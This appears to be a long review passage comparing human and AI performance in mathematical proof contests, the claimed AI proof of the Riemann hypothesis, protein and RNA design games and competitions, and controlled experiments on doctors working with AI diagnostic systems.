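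Li and colleagues conclude that the system was strong at carrying out a plan and weaker at deciding what to do next. It was also bad at keeping track of its earlier findings. In session 4 it built a fast but unreliable way to score rules, with a warning attached. Later summaries omitted the warning, and by session 44 the system had recorded a false upper bound of 1.7802. In session 8 it had proved a criterion that would have ruled out this bound, but it lost track of that too. A machine test, rather than a person, exposed the error 25 days later.

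This is a single run, described by the people who steered it, and nobody repeated it without their instructions. But the session records show what the system was doing before each intervention, so they are better evidence of who had an idea than most recollections. The records can't show whether the system would eventually have changed course by itself, or whether a later model would need the same help.

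### From an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis to a simpler proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that all of them, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line, called the critical line. Until the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved this for about 41.7% of the zeros.

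*More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (2026) describes how Anthropic ran an internal version of Claude on the hypothesis in late July. Claude generated more than 600 approaches. Its agents had instructions to test each idea on similar functions for which the hypothesis is known to be false, since an argument that also "proves" it for those functions must be wrong. None of the approaches led to a proof, and 106 survived as consistent fragments. Over two sessions, this work led to a different theorem, that more than 67.25% of the zeros are on the line and simple (not repeated).

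Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, then found a simpler proof. Claude's argument builds a huge matrix and compares several measures of its size. Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, replaces all of this with one inequality. For $N$ zeros,

$$\text{number of simple zeros on the line} \;\ge\; 2N - S,$$

where $S$ is a sum over all pairs of zeros that depends on the distance between them. Earlier attempts of this kind needed every term in $S$ to be non-negative, and could guarantee that only by assuming that the zeros lay on the line or extremely close to it. Lamzouri showed that the inequality holds without this condition. A known theorem puts $S$ at no more than about $1.3275N$, which gives Claude's 67.25%.

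His method also gave two results that are not in Claude's paper. At least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line or both, and the average of the share that are simple and the share on the line is at least 83.62%. In Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*, he compares Claude to heavy machinery that pulls a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully to learn how it got there.

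Live Science's headline says Claude's failed attempt led Lamzouri to a breakthrough. That is a little misleading, because Claude had already turned the failure into a theorem, and Lamzouri worked from that. His own contribution was to see why the theorem was true and to derive more from it. Both of his new estimates were out of date ten weeks later, when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis put every zero on the critical line. The first rose to 100%. The second rose to about 85%, because Bui and Heath-Brown had already shown that at least 70.37% of the zeros are simple if the hypothesis is true. His simpler method hasn't lost its value in the same way.

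### First Proof

The First Proof tests began in February 2026, when 11 mathematicians published ten lemmas (small theorems) from their unpublished work and gave everyone a week to prove them with AI. The rules barred human mathematical input. But Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that several entries seemed to result from week-long conversations with mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had worked with "expert feedback". In its own account, OpenAI adds that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done by itself.

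A month later, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reported about five correct proofs from OpenAI and six from Google, whose team said nobody had intervened. Between them, the two companies had solved about eight problems, while people using public models had solved three in total. Better unreleased models or help from mathematicians could explain this gap.

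For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at ten new problems, with no further interaction (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). About 30 specialists graded the anonymous solutions, and a solution passed if it needed at most minor repairs.

| Round, 2026 | Longest human proof allowed | Who ran the systems | Best system | Solved by at least one system |
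|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5 pages | The entrants | About 6 of 10 | About 8 of 10 |
| June | 8 pages | First Proof | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| October | 12 pages | First Proof | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The best system in June was ProofCouncil, in which several chatbots check and improve one another's answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives its score as six, while Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives six or seven. Johannes Schmitt, one of its developers, looked at the three problems that no system had solved. He told Castelvecchi that in some cases the systems were missing one "critical and unexpected idea" from the human solution, and in others they had the right approach but couldn't work out all the details.

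The organisers chose ten problems that their contributors had already solved. They had also tried the problems on several AI models beforehand, and none solved any of the ten. Nobody gave the same problems to other mathematicians with a 24-hour limit. The test was therefore not really a contest between people and machines, but it does show that a person had found an idea that four AI systems couldn't find in a day.

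By October the systems had found such ideas for every problem in a new set. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888 and that GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists four correct solutions for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and none for Humanize, which used an open-weight model. Siege left five problems unanswered because a wrong answer could now score below zero.

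*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October results into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. The comparison is still informative because the best score rose even though the October problems had longer human proofs. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that ProofCouncil used GPT-6 Astra along with other models. In October, ProofCouncil relied on other models for the kind of feedback that OpenAI's mathematicians had given its models in February.

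None of the rounds tested the kind of judgement that Li and colleagues supplied. *First Proof* (2026), the organisers' original paper, limits the experiment to the last stage of research, when the question and the framework are already clear. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

### Did the computer prove the right statement?

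Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but not whether the theorem proved is the one people care about. When OpenAI announced ten new results in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem.

OpenAI's formal disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture drew this objection. A group is a set of symmetries or other operations that one can combine and undo. From a group, mathematicians can build an object called its von Neumann algebra. Alain Connes proposed that for groups with two properties, known as ICC and property (T), the algebra determines the group completely. A counterexample therefore needs two different groups that have both properties and the same algebra.

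*ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) separately disproves the original conjecture by constructing two explicit groups that meet all its conditions. Zhou describes OpenAI's construction as an infinite family of such groups that differ in one of their building blocks. His two groups have the same building blocks and differ only in how one acts on the other. A narrower version of the conjecture, about groups called higher-rank lattices, is unaffected. Zhou had a draft by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. His counterexample came mainly from GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools, under his guidance. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of computer-checked mathematics, lists it as a conditional formalization, meaning that the computer check assumes some of the ingredients.

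People sometimes notice that an AI result is not what it was claimed to be. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed them as open, recognised that the model had found solutions in existing papers he had not known about, and Weil deleted his post.

Proofs are harder to check when hundreds are released at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Only ten results came with the prompts that produced them, so outsiders can't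 tell how much human guidance the others had.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, writes that no human has read it and that Alpöge estimates a readable version would take more than 250,000 pages.

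Pagel describes the mathematician's part in this kind of work as framing the question and steering, and notes that Alpöge reports repeated attempts with Claude. The framing can't have added much here, since the hypothesis has been famous for more than a century. The steering may have mattered more, but estimating how much would require a record like Li and colleagues' dated instructions, showing what Claude was doing before each intervention. Pagel adds that in such projects some AI agents now supervise others, compare their progress and abandon dead ends. Li and colleagues still had to make those decisions for their system in June and July.

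People disagree about who should get the credit for work like this. The Leiden Declaration, drawn up by an interdisciplinary group of researchers in June 2026, calls on mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship". A human author can answer for mistakes, as Zhou does when he takes sole responsibility for his paper. But listing only human names would mislead readers if a model found the main construction. Zhou lists himself as the only author and says plainly that AI tools found most of it. That seems a sensible compromise, though it doesn't show how much his guidance contributed.

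Earlier mathematicians also have a claim to credit for AI-assisted proofs. In the June round of First Proof, several AI solutions to one problem contained phrases and notation copied from an uncited paper by the problem's author. In October, reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

The other dispute is about what a proof is for. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to understand and share a proof. It should give readers their own reasons to believe a theorem. A proof that nobody can read fails this test, even if every line is correct.

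There are good replies to this. De Toffoli and Duede themselves admit that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, whereas Lean checks every step. A true statement can also be useful before anyone understands why it is true. For a century, mathematicians have proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, including Bui and Heath-Brown's result on simple zeros, and all of them now hold without that assumption.

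But mathematicians have not yet learned from the proof why the hypothesis is true, and Pagel expects it to contain undiscovered links between areas of mathematics. Daniel Litt argued in an essay earlier in the year that mathematicians would still have plenty to do if they had a library of every possible proof, because their job is to understand things. Lamzouri understood Claude's theorem on the zeros within weeks, but the full proof is so long that someone who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it. People will probably have to rely on AI to find the parts worth understanding.

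## Protein design, RNA design and other scientific contests

Contests between people and programs in biology depend on experiments, because nobody can be sure how a new molecule behaves until a laboratory has made it. These experiments are slower than a computer's check of a formal proof, and their results are sometimes ambiguous.

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the sequence, while design means finding a sequence that will produce a desired shape or function. *Protein engineering* puts the number of possible sequences for a chain of 100 amino acids at about $10^{130}$. Judges score a prediction by comparing it with a structure that experimenters have not yet published, but scoring a design requires a laboratory to make the molecule and test whether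 it folds or sticks to its target.

### Foldit's players and the software they beat

The University of Washington released Foldit, an online game about protein folding, in 2008. Players bend and twist a protein on screen. Rosetta, the university's modelling software, estimates the protein's energy, and a lower energy earns a higher score.

The game's best-known result came in 2011, with an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Researchers had X-ray measurements of its crystals but needed a roughly correct model to interpret them. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) reports that all the available programs failed with the existing models, as did mr-rosetta, which had an outstanding record on difficult structures. Foldit players then generated over a million models, starting from an earlier,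 less suitable structure, and mr-rosetta solved the crystal structure using one of them. The core of that model was no more accurate than the crystal structures, taken from related enzymes, that had failed. The players did better on a flap that lies near the active site and has an unusual shape in this enzyme.

This was a clear win over the software of 2011, although a program had to complete the solution. The players' models could be checked against the X-ray data, so it didn't matter that nearly all of them were useless. But the programs were not strong AI systems, and they have since improved enormously. CASP (2026), which runs the main structure-prediction contest, dates the jump to 2020, when many models of single proteins became about as accurate as experiments. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one entrant got the overall fold right for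 every target in the 2024 contest.

Massive Science reports that in 2012, players rearranged part of an enzyme that scientists had designed, making it work 18 times better than the original. This comparison doesn't show how much a program could have improved the enzyme, then or now.

One Foldit experiment asked players to invent whole proteins. In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues gave players a stretched-out chain of 60 to 100 amino acids and seven days to find both a shape and a sequence. The researchers tested 146 of the designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded into stable structures. These came from 36 players and included 20 different folds, one of which nobody had seen in nature.

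The game needed several fixes first. Players' top-scoring early designs were long helices with no core, which had low energy but would not settle into one shape. After the researchers added rules against this, 6 of 12 designs folded, all of them bundles of helices. The researchers then limited the helices to get more variety. The new designs looked as good as experts' designs, but only 4 of 37 folded.

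Players found a flaw in Rosetta, which underestimated the energy needed to bend a protein chain into strained positions. Professional users had not noticed because they started from pieces of natural proteins, where such positions are rare. KataGo similarly had trouble with rings of stones because they seldom came up in its practice games. After the researchers corrected the energy calculation and gave players better tools, 46 of 97 designs folded.

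That 47% was higher than earlier published rates for proteins of the same type, the baseline Koepnick and colleagues use. The game's records also show that players searched differently from Rosetta. The five players who produced one successful design went back and tried alternatives at 17 points, while a typical automatic run of Rosetta branched twice. Players were also more willing to make a design much worse temporarily to reach a better one. These differences are well documented, but they don't show how many of Rosetta's own designs would have folded in the same laboratory.

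Since then, deep-learning programs have made it routine to design new protein structures. Players still help fit models to experimental data. In a contest described in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, a Foldit team built a more accurate crystal structure than trained crystallographers, students or automatic programs. The judges left out the disordered parts of the protein. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* reports that players were still improving published structures in 2025. Those structures may be many years old, so an up-to-date program might make some of the same corrections.

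Foldit players have also designed small drug-like molecules. *Drugit* describes ten rounds in which players suggested several thousand molecules meant to bind a human protein. Computer screening and an expert panel chose which ones to make. One bound the protein in the way its player had intended. That was a real discovery, but it can't count as a win over a program because there were no program's suggestions to compare it with.

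### Eterna and the RNA puzzles

RNA has only four kinds of unit, and a strand folds mainly because its units pair with each other. In Eterna, a game that began in 2010, players get a pattern of pairs and try to find a sequence that will fold into it. A laboratory then makes some of the designs, so players can learn from the failures.

In 2014 Eterna's researchers reported that the players' designs had beaten those of existing programs in a year of laboratory tests. EteRNABot, a program the researchers built from the players' design rules, had also beaten them. *Minimization of the E. coli ribosome, aided and optimized by community science* attributes the players' success to human insight and to the huge number of strategies they tried. EteRNABot shows that at least some of that insight was easy to write down as rules a program could follow.

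The Eterna100, a set of 100 RNA design puzzles from 2016, requires no laboratory tests. A program predicts how a sequence would fold, and the puzzle is solved if the prediction matches the target shape. Players had solved all 100, while the best design program in the original tests solved 54. Two years later, a program called NEMO solved 95. Because each check is instant, a program can try huge numbers of sequences and keep the ones that pass.

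The OpenKnot challenges test harder shapes called pseudoknots, in which units inside a loop pair with units outside it, making the structure difficult to predict. *De novo design of RNA pseudoknots with deep learning* (Townley, Kladwang and colleagues, 2026) compared experienced Eterna players with AI design programs on 57 pseudoknots. The laboratory treated each RNA with a chemical that mostly attaches to unpaired, flexible units. A design's score is the percentage of its units that react as the target shape requires, and it passes if it scores above 90.

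In the first round, which used 17 shapes, players clearly did better than the AI methods. Of the six AI methods, only one did well, and most of the others never reached the pass mark. The organisers then noticed that RNet, a neural network, could predict the laboratory scores quite well, especially for bad designs. They gave players access to it, several AI teams built it into their methods, and everyone tried the same 17 shapes again. This time every method passed on at least 80% of the shapes it attempted, and players and programs did not differ significantly.

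Neither side regained its earlier advantage on new shapes. In each of the next two rounds, players succeeded on 19 of 20 shapes, and so did the AI methods taken together. Both sides failed on one of the shapes. These results don't prove that the two sides were equal, because one failure in 20 is compatible with any true failure rate up to about 25%.

A stricter test changed one or both units of a pair to see whether they were partners. The test was passed by 90% of the AI designs and 75% of the players' designs, again not a significant difference. The researchers also tried to image the best designs for one elaborate shape that a player had proposed. The players' design appeared clumped or unfolded and was not imaged, while three of the AI designs formed all seven required stems as single molecules. This is only one shape, but the result gives no sign that people still lead.

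The comparison was somewhat uneven. The AI side had several programs to choose from, and one of the best, Struct2SeQ-SHAPE, entered its designs for the longest shapes after the first results were out. *Struct2SeQ* also reports generating 98,000 sequences per shape, far more than a person could consider. RNet had learned from earlier Eterna experiments, so the players' past work helped the programs catch up with them in less than a year.

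### Experts and servers at CASP

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, explains that entrants predict structures that are not yet public, so nobody can look up the answer. Automatic servers compete alongside expert groups, who have more time and can use the servers' models, so an expert group's entry is usually the work of people and AI together.

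In the 2024 contest, CASP16, experts kept their clearest lead over automated servers in predicting RNA structures. Before then, the servers' predictions had nearly always been worse than the experts', and worse even than the most similar structure already published. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that, on a score where 1 is a perfect match, servers had previously averaged 0.067 below that published structure but averaged 0.022 above it in 2024. The assessment still ranks human-guided modelling ahead of the servers.

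The experts' margin over AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's leading structure program at the time, was fairly small. *DRfold2 is a deep learning-based tool that enables efficient and accurate RNA* reports average scores of the same kind for 20 RNA molecules. A group called Vfold came first with 0.566, and the AlphaFold 3 server came seventh with 0.501. Vfold combined AlphaFold 3 with known structures of similar molecules, so the 0.065 difference reflects what the group added through those structures and any choices its members made. The two averages don't show how much each contributed.

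A newer program has probably reduced the gap on RNA. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that RNAbpFlow, from Virginia Tech, got 12 of 14 RNA structures right in a blind test, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3. Existing programs that rely on evolutionary data still do somewhat better on larger and more complicated RNAs.

Some apparent expertise is just extra computing. A structure prediction program gives slightly different answers each time it runs, so a group can run it thousands of times and pick the most promising result. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold 3 was slightly better on protein complexes than methods built on its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, but that the difference disappeared when groups ran AlphaFold 2 on a massive scale. An expert group that beats a single run of a server may therefore have won because it ran its program many more times.

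CASP partly remedied this in the second stage of its 2026 contest by offering all groups the same large collection of AlphaFold-based models after the servers' deadline. A group with little computing power could then compete by choosing well among them. This doesn't completely isolate human judgement, since the choosing may also be automatic and better-resourced groups could still add their own models.

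AI programs were more obviously weak on antibodies. An antibody attaches to its target with loops that vary from one antibody to the next, so programs can learn little from related proteins about where it will attach. CASP's organisers describe antibodies as a major failure area for deep learning. In 2024 the group of Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda nevertheless got more than 60% of the antibody structures right, far ahead of the other groups, without using AlphaFold as its main method. People chose and built that alternative, but the group won more by using a different program than by judging individual antibodies well.

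The organisers made antibodies and similar complexes a separate category for CASP17, which reported its results in Rome at the end of November 2026. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in that category and several others. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel on a supercomputer, scores the candidates and automatically picks the best. The article is based on the team's own account and gives rankings without accuracy figures, so antibodies may still be a weak point.

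Advice for working scientists still favours involving an expert. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* concludes that expert intervention can often produce better models than software alone. The published rankings don't fairly measure how much this helps, because they don't compare experts and servers that use the same programs and the same number of runs.

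### Open competitions to design binders

Since 2024 the Swiss company Adaptyv Bio has run competitions to design binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target, as antibodies do. Anyone can send in designs, and the company makes and tests a selection.

The first target was EGFR, a receptor involved in many cancers. *Crowdsourced Protein Design* reports that entrants submitted more than 1,800 designs over two rounds and the company tested 601. The paper measures binding strength by $K_D$, roughly the concentration at which half the target is occupied, so a lower number is better. The best design that started from an existing binder reached 1.21 nanomolar, while the best one from scratch bound about 68 times more weakly, at 82 nanomolar.

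The choice of starting molecule therefore mattered a great deal. Cradle, the company that won the second round, gives its account in *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity*. Of the 400 designs tested, only two, including Cradle's, bound more tightly than the approved cancer drug cetuximab. According to Constance's *Optimizing Cetuximab*, Cradle started from cetuximab itself and used its software to improve the framework around the parts that bind. The rules allowed this as long as a design differed from known drugs in at least ten positions. People chose the starting point, and much of the credit also belongs to whoever developed cetuximab.

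*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) gives the closest comparison between competition entrants and an AI system working alone. Anthropic had two of its Claude models design binders for 16 targets, in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. The models chose the binding site on each target, installed and ran open-source design programs, and ranked 30 designs per target. Nobody changed the designs before two outside laboratories made and tested them. One target gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15, 354 (27%) bound. Adaptyv Bio had also held competitions for six of the targets. Of the competition entries, the table counts only those designed from scratch, and it excludes antibodies and short peptides.

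| Target | Competition entries that bound | Claude's designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 36 of 94 (38%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| RBX1 | 9 of 245 (4%) | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 69 of 666 (10%) | 19 of 90 (21%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 6 of 100 (6%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| EGFR | 20 of 284 (7%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 106 (1%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

The differences on the first four targets are too large to be chance, and those on the last two are not. For RBX1, the researchers also made the competition's winning protein again and tested it on the same plate as Claude's designs. Claude's best design had a $K_D$ of 3.9 nanomolar, and the winner's was 45. (Pooling all the measurements of Claude's design gives 7.0.)

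The people in these competitions used AI design programs too, and some of the TREM2 entrants were themselves AI agents. The table therefore mostly compares people using AI with an AI system that had similar tools. The comparison isn't controlled, since Claude's reading list included reports or results from four of the six competitions, and each single-target session had a computing budget of $10,000. The entrants ranged from experts to amateurs, so their average is a fairly weak baseline. Shanehsazzadeh did not have experts run a matching campaign and does not claim that Claude would beat them.

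Entrants kept an advantage only on the Nipah virus, where their tightest binders were better than any of Claude's. Their designers report that these binders attach to the stalk of the viral protein. Claude's designs targeted the head, which the virus uses to attach to cells. Claude usually chose the sites where a target's natural partners bind, so a team that looked elsewhere could find something it had missed. Shanehsazzadeh's comparison does not record whether a person or a program first suggested the stalk.

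People also wrote about 16,000 words of instructions before Claude began. Roughly a third was scientific guidance, covering which programs to use and how to judge a design. The main filter was a score that combined the confidence of three structure-prediction programs. On 3,532 designs from earlier work, this score had separated binders from failures better than AlphaFold 3's confidence did, with an average precision of 0.66 against 0.55.

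Claude's final ranking of its designs followed this score closely and was no better than the score alone. The ranking was still useful. Of the designs that Claude ranked first, 49% bound, compared with 27% of all its designs. But the score was poor at predicting complete failures. None of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound, although they scored almost as high as the designs for some successful targets.

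Human expertise clearly went into the instructions, but nobody ran Claude without them to measure how much that expertise helped. The instructions worked without an expert present, and Anthropic has published them. Adaptyv Bio reports that its laboratory managed to produce 95% of Claude's designs, matching the best rate in its EGFR competition, which had hundreds of expert designers.

### Quantum Moves and the weak baseline

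A person can also appear to beat a program because the researchers used the program badly. This happened with Quantum Moves, a game from Aarhus University in Denmark. *Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015) describes the task as moving a simulated atom from one place to another without making it slosh. The player uses a mouse to control a simulated beam of light, which drags the atom. The faster the atom has to move, the harder this is. A good path could help physicists operate a quantum computer.

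In 2016 the game's makers reported in *Nature* that players had found better solutions than purely numerical methods, and built new algorithms from what the players had done. The claim was appealing because it suggested that ordinary people had useful intuitions about quantum physics. A year earlier, the designers had left open whether players succeeded through skill, some understanding of the physics or luck.

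In *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (2017), the physicist Dries Sels doubted the result. People are good at seeing three-dimensional shapes, which could explain their success at Foldit, but they have no everyday experience of quantum mechanics. Sels tried coordinate ascent, a standard method that improves one part of a solution at a time while holding the rest fixed. It beat every player by a very large margin.

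The computer scientist Allan Grønlund then repeated the test in *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019). He confirmed Sels's result and found that GRAPE, the field's usual algorithm, also beat every player when it started from random values. So did a basic version of Krotov's method, another standard algorithm. That basic version also beat the algorithm used in the *Nature* paper, which was itself based on Krotov's method. The researchers had therefore set up their algorithm badly, since the method was good enough to beat the players. They retracted the *Nature* paper in 2020.

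If $h$ is the person's score, $b$ the score of the program in the comparison and $b^*$ the score of the best program available at the time, the reported margin splits into two parts:

$$h-b = (h-b^*) + (b^*-b).$$

To measure a human advantage, we have to compare people's results with those of the best algorithm. Quantum Moves players beat the algorithm they were compared with, but the best algorithm did better than they did. Foldit players improved an enzyme 18-fold, but that figure compares their design with the original enzyme, and nobody knows how well the best algorithm would have done.

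The evidence from the 2011 virus enzyme is stronger. The researchers had tried all the programs they could get, and the developers of mr-rosetta worked on the project themselves. Although the developers had the skill and motive to make their program succeed, it still needed the players' model.

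## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

Some experiments test people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, which provides the fair baseline that Quantum Moves lacked. By mid-2023 researchers had published more than a hundred of these experiments, and on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Newer experiments in medical diagnosis have mostly found the same. In one of them, one cause was that doctors who were wrong kept their own answer about half the time when the AI showed them the right one.

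### The meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for papers from January 2020 to June 2023, found 5,126 and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments. Many experiments tried several versions of a task or an AI system, so there were 370 comparisons in all. For each one, the researchers subtracted the average score of the better member from the average score of the team, and divided by the standard deviation $s$ of the scores:

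$$g = c\,\frac{\bar x_{\text{team}} - \max(\bar x_{\text{human}},\,\bar x_{\text{AI}})}{s}.$$

The factor $c$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. The result is Hedges' $g$, and a positive value means synergy. The pooled value was −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of its better member's scores, compared with the 50th for a team that matched that member.

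Compared with people alone, the pooled value was +0.64, so the average team did better than about 74% of people working alone. This is clear evidence that AI improves people's performance, though the value may be somewhat inflated because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people.

These averages hide large differences between experiments.

| Comparisons included | Team against its better member ($g$) | 95% interval |
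|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Subtasks divided in advance | +0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

The −0.54 is the most relevant figure for strong AI systems, but it comes from experiments in which the AI only had to outperform the participants, not the best people at the task.

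In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks went better because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. Only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, too few to rule out an average effect of zero, although the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant. The researchers tested each factor separately, so creation tasks may also look better partly because the AI of the time was worse at them than people were.

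### Choosing whom to believe

The fake hotel reviews show how a team can be less accurate than the program alone. People scored 55%, the program 73% and the two together 69%. A review is either fake or genuine, so whenever the person and the program disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 48% of the reviews, and people would have to choose the correct answer in 69% of those disagreements to match the program. The team's score implies that they did so in only about 60%. If they had always chosen correctly, the team would have scored 88%.

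For the bird photographs, where the team reached 90%, the same calculation implies that people chose correctly in about 86% of the cases where only one partner was right. Both tasks used the same interface and equally accurate programs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Two tasks are too few to prove this, but it would explain why teams gained where people were the stronger partner and lost where the AI was.

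### Learning when to trust the AI

People might choose better if they found out afterwards whether they or the AI had been right. In a re-analysis first posted in December 2025, Berger and colleagues found that only ten of the same 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The average $g$ was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither is clearly different from zero.

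Feedback made a larger difference when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, the average was +0.30. With explanations alone, it was −0.31, the only one of these four averages clearly different from zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong.

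The evidence for it is thin, because only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. The direction of the results stayed the same when the researchers controlled for other features of the experiments, one at a time. They argue that their figures may understate the benefit, since most experiments average over all the cases, including early ones, before participants had learned anything.

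In three experiments with case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a better AI more closely, as long as they had useful signals to learn from. Following the AI more closely can bring a team up to the AI's level, but to exceed that level, people also have to learn when the AI is wrong.

### Doctors, AI and both together

The papers in the meta-analysis are too old to cover current language models. The table shows four newer experiments in medicine that scored doctors alone, an AI system alone and doctors with the AI. The experiments used different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

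| Experiment | AI system | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, 2024 | GPT-4 | 74% | About 90% | 76% |
| General medicine, 2025 | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85% |
| Lung disease, 2025 | LungDiag | 0.541 (best doctor) | 0.745 | 0.834 |
| Kidney disease, 2026 | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial, in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Access to the model made almost no difference to their scores, although the model alone did far better than the doctors working without it.

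Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix this with a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis and then compared it with the doctor's. The 70 doctors scored 82% if they answered before consulting the AI and 85% if they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), but that score comes from only 30 answers, so its small lead over the doctors who used it could be chance.

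The kidney trial used a newer model and harder cases. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, recruited 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the three the doctor listed. The doctors did much better with GPT-5's suggestions but still scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 alone. Campagner and colleagues describe a similar "dominance trap" in clinical datasets where the AI performed very well.

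The lung experiment, which tested *LungDiag*, is the exception. *LungDiag* is a specialised program that diagnoses respiratory diseases from health records, and it beat all nine respiratory physicians who tried the same records. When the physicians used it, they beat both their own unaided F1 scores and the program's, which is synergy with a system stronger than the people. F1 penalises both missed and false diagnoses, and a perfect score is 1. The program scored 0.745 for its first choice but 0.927 for its top three, so a doctor who chose well from its shortlist could improve on it. The test was small, with only 110 records.

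Doctors also did better with AI when they had to question a patient instead of reading a written case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors were right in 65% of consultations without an AI assistant and 75% with one.

### Ignored advice, accepted errors and anchoring

Under-reliance means overriding the AI when it is right, and over-reliance means accepting its answer when it is wrong. In the kidney trial, under-reliance led to far more wrong answers than over-reliance did. Doctors first answered alone and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and in 93 of these the doctor's final answer was still wrong. These 93 were about a third of all answers in the AI group, more than enough to account for the gap between the doctors and GPT-5.

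Of the 69 answers that were right at first, 1 became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so the figure doesn't show how often doctors give in to wrong suggestions.

The doctors in the AI group got only 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, perhaps because they made less effort knowing that help was coming. The fairest measure of the benefit is therefore the 20-point difference between the two groups' final scores, not the 32 points by which the AI group improved on its first answers.

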